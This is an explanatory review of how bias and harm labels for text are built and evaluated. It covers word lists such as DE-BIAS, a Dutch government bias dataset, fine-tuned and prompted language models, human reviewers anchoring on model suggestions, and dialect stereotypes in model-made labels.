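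Such an exemption should raise agreement, since quotation marks are easy to see. Indirect speech is harder. In the clinical study, "His wife relates that he has been increasingly argumentative" counts as neutral because the judgement is the wife's. Yet the doctor chose to record it, and the next doctor who reads it may think less of the patient. The labels omit this possible harm, so software trained on them will learn that reported insults are harmless. Two separate labels would avoid this, one for whether the word appears in someone else's speech and one for whether the writer adopts or challenges it.

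#### Showing more text

The third option is to show annotators the surrounding text. This keeps every case in the data, but it takes longer and its effect on agreement is uncertain. Annotators may learn from a paragraph that "claims" refers to insurance, or they may find more to disagree about. Landi and colleagues cut passages with a window of 200 characters around each term, which may leave out who is speaking. A team could measure the benefit of context by showing half of its annotators only the sentence and the other half the full page, but none of these studies did so.

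### What a team can claim for each group of terms

A team that labels prohibited terms can claim that a sentence contains a word a particular organisation does not want its writers to use. The label is useful for editing documents if the rule exempts quotations, explanations and official names. It does not establish that the writer was hostile or that everyone in the group objects to the word. To make the stronger claim that the word does harm wherever it appears, the team would need evidence from many real sentences and from the people concerned.

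For **conditionally biased terms**, the list can only pick out sentences for review. Annotators should first record which meaning the word has, then whether the sentence treats a group unfairly. The high agreement on meanings in the database and slang studies suggests that the first step can be fairly reliable. If a team reports one κ for both steps, easy decisions about meaning may hide disagreement about bias.

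A match with a context-sensitive term such as "difficult" or "happy" is weak evidence of bias, because these words are too common and their effect depends too much on the rest of the sentence. Labels for these terms are judgements that depend on who the readers were and how much text they saw, and the team should report both. Omissions also cannot be found by matching words against a list, a problem that participants in the DE-BIAS workshops raised, particularly for collections about LGBTQIA+ people and colonial history.

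### Why lists need dates and owners

Whether a word is listed can change as its meaning changes, which may happen in only one language. The English DE-BIAS list includes "queer" because the word was once an insult, but the Italian list leaves it out because Italian speakers adopted it more recently and with a positive meaning.

People also change their wording, both towards and away from recommended terms. After Nesterov and colleagues collected their data, Wikidata editors changed the main title of one entry from "Berbers" to "Amazigh", as *Words Matter* would recommend. In another entry they replaced "enslaved person" with "slave", against the guide's advice. A researcher who searched a few months later would have found different terms in the same entries.

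The Dutch government dataset has a related problem, since its keywords come from guides published in 2018 and 2021 but its documents go back to 2010. A "biased" label on an older document may mean that the wording was already objectionable at the time, or only that it conflicts with later advice. DE-BIAS also flags old texts by present standards, partly because the date of a record is often unknown, but it includes explanations of how the meaning of a flagged term has changed.

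Rose and Welter, in *Editorial Guidelines for the DE-BIAS Vocabulary*, explain how to maintain a word list. Editors describe what a word meant in the past and what it means now, mark whether it also has harmless uses, cite a source and add their name so that others can ask questions. They can retire a term completely, or stop the software from flagging it while keeping the explanation. KU Leuven, a Belgian university, maintains the vocabulary. The editors' spreadsheet has no field for the date of the last review, although the published version records changes.

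If a dataset stored the version of the word list used for each label, labels for prohibited terms would be simple to correct. When the list's owner removed a word, software could find every sentence labelled biased only because of that word. Someone would still have to reread the sentences in the other two groups.

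## Models that apply or learn the written definition

Researchers can use a language model in this work in two ways. They can train it on labelled sentences and test it on new ones, which gives some idea of what a model can learn from the labels. They can also put the guidelines in a prompt and have the model label sentences as an additional annotator. A trained model may fail because the labels are inconsistent. A prompted model may not have been trained on those labels, so its mistakes are more likely to come from the guidelines or from what it learned about bias in earlier training.

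De Swart and colleagues tested both approaches on the Dutch government sentences. They fine-tuned three small language models on DGDB, added a fourth that specialised in Dutch hate speech, and prompted two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini. In one test, the sentences contained keywords that also appeared in the training data. In the other, the team removed the 12 rarest keywords from the training data and tested the models on the 69 sentences that contained them.

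| Model | F1, familiar keywords | F1, held-out keywords |
|---|---|---|
| BERTje (Dutch) | 0.812 | 0.554 |
| RobBERT (Dutch) | 0.811 | 0.499 |
| SentenceBERT (multilingual) | 0.785 | 0.390 |
| DALC-BERT (Dutch hate speech) | 0.792 | 0.531 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | Not reported | 0.559 |
| GPT-4o mini, prompted | Not reported | 0.550 |

De Swart and colleagues conclude that trained models do much better than prompted ones. That may be true for familiar keywords, but their table gives no GPT scores for those, and on the held-out keywords BERTje and the two GPT models score about the same. The held-out scores are also unreliable because they come from only 69 sentences. BERTje's score rose from 0.435 to 0.554 just because the team left some unbiased sentences out of the training data.

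### Which F1 score is it?

For a model, F1 combines precision with recall (the share of sentences labelled "biased" that the model flags). With two labels, one can calculate F1 for the "biased" label alone, average the scores for both labels (macro-F1), or pool all the decisions (micro-F1), which here gives the share of correct answers. Micro- and macro-F1 are not generally equal, and the difference matters when one label is rare, but a footnote in the Dutch report treats them as equal whenever there are two labels.

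BERTje was right on 93% of the unbiased sentences and 63% of the biased ones. With DGDB's base rate of 25.3%, 1,000 test sentences would come out like this:

| | BERTje: biased | BERTje: not biased |
|---|---|---|
| **Labelled biased (253)** | 159 | 94 |
| **Labelled not biased (747)** | 52 | 695 |

F1 for "biased" = (2 × 159) / (2 × 159 + 94 + 52) ≈ 0.69

F1 for "not biased" = (2 × 695) / (2 × 695 + 94 + 52) ≈ 0.90

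Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, about 0.80, and micro-F1 is (159 + 695) / 1,000, or about 0.85. The published 0.812 is closest to macro-F1. An official who wants to find biased sentences would care more about the F1 score for the biased class, which is 0.69. BERTje misses more than a third of the biased sentences, and about a quarter of the sentences it flags are labelled "not biased".

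### Did BERTje learn bias or words?

De Swart and colleagues examined some of BERTje's decisions with LIME, a tool that removes words from a sentence and records how the model's answer changes. The search keywords and words about ethnic background, gender and sex contributed strongly to a "biased" label, while neutral-sounding terms such as "reports" and "integration process" had the opposite effect.

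Every sentence in DGDB contains a keyword, so the presence of one doesn't distinguish biased sentences from unbiased ones, but knowing which keyword appears can help a great deal. For example, if 90 of 100 sentences with one keyword are labelled biased, and only 10 of 100 with another, a program that used only the keyword could be right 90% of the time. The Dutch report gives no score for such a program, which would have been a useful comparison for BERTje's 0.812.

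On the held-out test, BERTje's score fell by a third, and its accuracy ranged from 0% for some of the new words to 100% for others. This is the best evidence that it relies on words, because a model that had learned to recognise stereotyping or exclusion should have done reasonably well on prejudiced sentences containing unfamiliar words. BERTje also misclassified every test sentence with the familiar keyword *nieuwkomer* (newcomer).

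Still, BERTje correctly labelled every test sentence with *stroom*, which can mean electric current or a stream of refugees. That suggests it can use context, unless all of those sentences happened to have the same label. The rare keywords, which had ten examples or fewer each, may also have been harder for people too, but nobody measured how well people agreed about them. On balance, the results suggest that BERTje learned to recognise particular words more than bias, but a larger held-out test could change that conclusion. If the conclusion is right, an official who replaced a listed word with a new synonym would have a good chance of getting the same prejudice past the software.

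### A panel of prompted models

Miao and colleagues took the other route. Their system, MARS-Gov, puts each sentence through several prompted steps:

1. It retrieves relevant passages from Dutch law, writing guides and notes on DGDB's categories.
2. A "scout" lists the groups that the sentence might affect.
3. Nine "jurors", one for each topic, report on possible bias. If the scout has found a group that none of them covers, the system creates an extra juror for it (the "10th juror" of the paper's title).
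4. A fixed rule clears sentences that raise no alarm, which is about 65% of them.
5. A "judge" decides the rest, and another prompt rewrites the biased ones.

The judge's prompt restates DGDB's two conditions and restores the exemption for quotation and explanation. The prompt that de Swart and colleagues had given to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini lacked this exemption. It also included an instruction to flag any sentence with a word "that should be avoided" but didn't list the words, so the models had to infer which words were prohibited.

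These are the results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the four main models tested:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 0.524 | 0.907 | 0.664 |
| Prompt with 12 worked examples | – | – | 0.743 |
| One long prompt with retrieved passages | – | – | 0.812 |
| Full MARS-Gov | 0.865 | 0.895 | 0.880 |

With the short prompt, nearly half of the sentences that Gemini flagged were labelled unbiased. GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-R1 also flagged too many sentences, and with the full system they reached F1 scores of 0.853 to 0.878. Most of the improvement came from examples, retrieved passages and fuller instructions, which fits the earlier finding that models follow the wording of a definition closely. The separate jurors and judge added the last seven points. All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, and the scores are weak evidence of how newer ones would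 perform.

Miao and colleagues compare MARS-Gov's score of 0.880 with BERTje's 0.812, but the two numbers seem to measure different things. The 0.880 can be calculated from the precision and recall in the table, so it appears to be F1 for the "biased" label alone. BERTje's score on that measure is about 0.69, which would make MARS-Gov's advantage larger than reported.

Some of the MARS-Gov paper's other figures are harder to accept. Its table gives BERTje a recall (the share of biased sentences it finds) of 78.4%, but the original report gives 63%. At DGDB's base rate of biased sentences, MARS-Gov's precision and recall imply that it wrongly flags about 4.7% of unbiased sentences, but the paper reports 2.5%. These two figures would match only if about 15% of the test sentences were biased.

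The comparison on unfamiliar words has a similar problem. Miao and colleagues replaced bias terms in DGDB sentences with new expressions and kept the old labels. MARS-Gov scored 0.853 on this set, against 0.554 for BERTje and 0.499 for RobBERT. But the BERTje and RobBERT scores are identical to those in the Dutch report, which came from a different test on 69 unaltered sentences, so they were probably carried over. Keeping the old labels is also risky, because a sentence that was biased only in its use of *gehandicapte* may no longer be biased once that word is replaced.

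### How can a system agree more than the annotators?

Three of the most experienced Dutch annotators reached a κ of only 0.35, which corresponds to about 75% agreement between any two of them on the sentences they labelled. At DGDB's base rate, MARS-Gov's precision and recall imply that it matches about 94% of the labels. A system can agree with a set of labels more than the annotators agree with one another, but only up to a limit.

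Suppose that for every sentence, 86% of possible annotators would choose one label and 14% the other. Two annotators then agree when both pick the popular label or both pick the unpopular one:

0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.76

This is roughly the Dutch figure. An ideal system would always pick the label most annotators would choose, but it would match a single annotator's label only 86% of the time, since the other 14% depends on who did the labelling. This limit is slightly lower if some sentences are more disputed than others. BERTje, at 85%, is close to the limit. MARS-Gov is well above it, and would still be above it if the true κ were 0.51, the top of the widest margin of error estimated earlier.

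The final labels may be better than one would expect from the κ. If three people had voted on every sentence, their individual slips and quirks would partly cancel out, and the limit would rise to about 94%. Discussion and an expert's decisions on uncertain cases could have had a similar effect. If so, MARS-Gov matched the judgement that the annotators shared.

The other possibility is that MARS-Gov reproduces labelling habits peculiar to DGDB. If one person labelled most of the sentences with a rare keyword, that person's opinion would look like a rule about the word. MARS-Gov isn't trained on the labels, but its designers tuned its alarm thresholds on DGDB, gave it notes on DGDB's categories, and told the scout to watch for DGDB keywords such as "parents", "newcomer" and "headscarf". If the notes drew on any of the test sentences, they could also have revealed some of the test labels.

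Results on other datasets count somewhat against the second reading. MARS-Gov had an F1 of 0.824 on a balanced sample of 1,000 posts from Social Bias Frames and 0.853 on Dutch tweets. A program that flagged everything would get 0.667 on either sample, so the system has learned, or been given, something that also works on other datasets. Several new experts could test the two readings directly by labelling a few hundred DGDB test sentences without seeing the old labels. If MARS-Gov matched the new majority labels about as well as it matches DGDB, the first reading would look right, though neither reading would make the labels valid.

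### Written criteria for toxic language

In *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity*, Hou (2024) had people and models label 400 tweets from Davidson and colleagues' collection, with and without written criteria. Two graduate students, one in marketing and one in linguistics, were asked only whether each tweet was toxic or offensive. Two other students, both linguists, had five hours of training in a detailed scheme.

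Under the scheme, a tweet is toxic only if it explicitly targets somebody else and is at least mildly aggressive. A tweet in which someone swears at their own bad luck is therefore not toxic. Annotators score aggression by adding one point for an insult or slur and half a point for each feature that strengthens it, such as a command or a rhetorical question.

| κ between | Without criteria | With criteria |
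|---|---|---|
| The two people | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4 and each person | 0.20 and 0.28 | 0.53 and 0.61 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo and each person | 0.31 and 0.35 | 0.40 and 0.40 |

This result points in the same direction as the randomised experiment by Röttger and colleagues, but it is much weaker evidence. Each condition had only two people, nobody labelled under both, and the second pair had more similar backgrounds as well as training and a group discussion. One annotator, a marketing student, reported struggling with African American English, which could account for a good part of the gap.

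The criteria also changed what counted as toxic. Judging from the published agreement scores, the untrained students marked about 46% and 33% of the tweets as toxic, and the trained students 18% or 19%. Hou wanted to stop annotators from penalising casual language and minority dialects, which probably explains some of the reduction. But the criteria also exclude attacks that are only implied, and much of the disagreement about harm concerns these attacks. No speakers of African American English checked whether the remaining labels were fair.

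The trained students agreed more about aggression (κ = 0.84) than about whether a tweet was aimed at someone (κ = 0.59). One student explained that a phrase counted as aggressive if some people saw it that way, regardless of how the writer had used it. Applying this rule is close to spotting words on a prohibited list, and it raises agreement in the same way.

GPT-4's agreement with the two trained students was much lower on the level of aggression (κ of only 0.35 and 0.38) than on the final label, which a team that compared only the final labels would not notice. Hou nevertheless recommends prompted models where trained annotators are unavailable. Hou also fine-tuned small models on labels from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and these matched the trained students better than models fine-tuned on the original crowd labels did (macro-F1 of 0.79 to 0.86, against 0.73 to 0.74). The comparison favoured them,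 though, because their training labels came from the same scheme as the test labels.

### When people check a model's labels

Many teams prefer to have a person review a model's labels rather than trust the model alone. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested the effect of such a review in a preregistered experiment in which 410 crowd workers labelled excerpts from community conversations. In the main part, the workers assigned themes such as "vaccine hesitancy" to 200 quotes from New Yorkers talking about the pandemic. Some workers saw no suggestions, while others saw labels from GPT-4 (the November 2023 version) or Llama 3.1 70B, either as text or already highlighted on the screen. Five people labelled each quote.

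The workers' majority labels included about 40% of GPT-4's labels when workers saw no suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they saw suggestions, depending on how these were presented on screen. Workers were no faster with suggestions, but they felt more confident.

The suggestions also raised the model's apparent performance. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the majority labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose similarly, from 0.44 to 0.79.

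Some of the workers may have changed their answers for good reasons, because the themes were complicated and a suggestion could point out something they had missed. The experiment has no independent correct answers, so it can't show how often that happened. It does show that labels from people who have seen a model's answers are a poor test of that model. Agreement among those people is weak evidence of reliability, since they all saw the same suggestions. One theme, basing decisions on data, went from 4 of the 200 quotes to 19, which would have changed the conclusions of anyone studying why people got vaccinated.

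Schroeder and colleagues did not test experts, and the labels in their study were themes of conversation rather than judgements of harm. An expert on discrimination may be more willing to overrule a model, or may trust it on a busy day. Until someone tests this, it is safest for people to label the text before seeing the model's answer, and for the team to keep both versions.

### Stereotypes in the models' own labels

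Anchoring on a model matters more if its errors affect some groups more than others. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, collected more than four million judgements between January and March 2026 from 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.

In one experiment, the models judged short introductions that differed only in the person's first name. The effects were small. For example, 18 of the 19 models rated people with names common among Black Americans as aggressive more often than people with typically white names, but the average difference was 1.2 percentage points and only one model's difference was statistically significant by itself. Some differences went the other way. All 19 models rated people with Black or Arab names as more hireable, perhaps because developers have tried to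 reduce this well-known form of discrimination.

Dialect had much larger effects. Törnberg wrote pairs of texts with the same content, one in standard American English and one in African American Vernacular English.

| Judgement | Average change for the African American version | Models showing it |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77 percentage points | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | −69 points | 19 of 19 |
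| Angry | +15 points | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic | +9 points | 18 of 19 |

The results for toxicity and anger are the most relevant to harm labels. "Professional tone" is a less clear test, because the phrase often refers to the conventions of standard English, though a model that applies those conventions will still put dialect speakers at a disadvantage. The toxicity result comes from only 20 pairs of messages, all confrontational. Törnberg produced the dialect versions by applying a list of grammatical features, so they may contain more dialect features than ordinary writing.

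A routine check against human labels could easily miss such effects. In a check of 200 texts, half of them with Black names, a difference of 1.2 points would change about one label. A gap of nine points is easier to see, but only if the team scores each dialect separately. The human labels may also share the bias, as Sap and colleagues found in crowd labels for tweets in African American English.

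The cues in these experiments are American, so the results may not hold for Dutch. A ministry could write its own sentence pairs, for instance two sentences about benefit claims that differ only in the nationality mentioned, and check whether the model labels them differently.

### Finding the source of a disagreement

None of these scores shows *why* annotators disagree about a definition. Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, suggest splitting a label into yes-or-no questions and having several annotators answer each one separately. The answers can reveal two different faults:

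- **A vague boundary.** Annotators often split almost evenly on one question. With five annotators, the test is how many texts get two or three "yes" votes, out of all texts that get at least one.
- **Overlapping categories.** Annotators answer "yes" to questions that belong to different categories, although the guidelines allow only one category per text.

Leaving out texts with no "yes" votes prevents a rare feature from looking clear just because everyone agrees that it is usually absent.

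Rair and colleagues tried this on 4,699 sentences from commercial documents, mostly in French. Five models labelled what kind of benefit, if any, each sentence used to persuade a buyer: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large (November 2024) and Qwen 2.5 72B. The question about mandatory requirements was the vaguest, and the models split almost evenly on 38% of the sentences where it came up. "Mandatory" could mean required by law, by contract or by practical need. Categories also often overlapped, with 45% of the sentences that fitted any category fitting at least two.

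Five human experts then sorted a sample into the categories. Their choices split most often between performance and user experience, the two categories that had also overlapped most in the models' answers. This gives some support to the finding about overlap, but there is less support for the findings on vague wording because the experts didn't answer the individual questions. The models may also share tendencies that people don't have.

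DGDB's rule can be split into seven questions. The answers below are an interpretation of three sentences discussed earlier. "Disputed" means a careful annotator could answer either way.

| Question | "The Tax Authority is working with affected parents" | "2022 showed a large influx of refugees" | A memorandum that criticises the word *gehandicapte* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it contain a prohibited term? | No | No | Yes |
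| Does it only quote or explain the term? | – | – | Yes |
| Does it stereotype? | No | Disputed | No |
| Does it exclude? | Disputed | No | No |
| Does it show a power imbalance? | Disputed | No | No |
| Does it show prejudice? | No | Disputed | No |
| Is the bias aimed at a specific group? | Disputed | Yes, if there is bias | No |

Most of the trouble comes from vague boundaries. "Power imbalance" may be the worst case, since almost any sentence about a tax authority and the public involves unequal power, and the rule doesn't specify when that makes the wording biased. The problem with the memorandum is instead that the guidelines conflict over whether the exemption applies. Annotators should agree on all seven answers, so the team has to correct the rule that combines them.

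Overlap matters less here than in the commercial documents. One annotator may call the refugee sentence a stereotype and another prejudice, but both will label it "biased". The single label doesn't show their different reasons, which would be a problem if the team later wanted to record types of bias.

Suppose five annotators vote three to two against calling the "parents" sentence biased. The team can't tell from the votes alone what to change. With separate answers, it might find that two of the three saw no exclusion, while the third saw exclusion but thought it wasn't aimed at a specific group. The team would then know to define exclusion more clearly and to decide whether leaving a group out counts as targeting it. If new annotators still split after those changes, the cause would more likely be a real difference of view.
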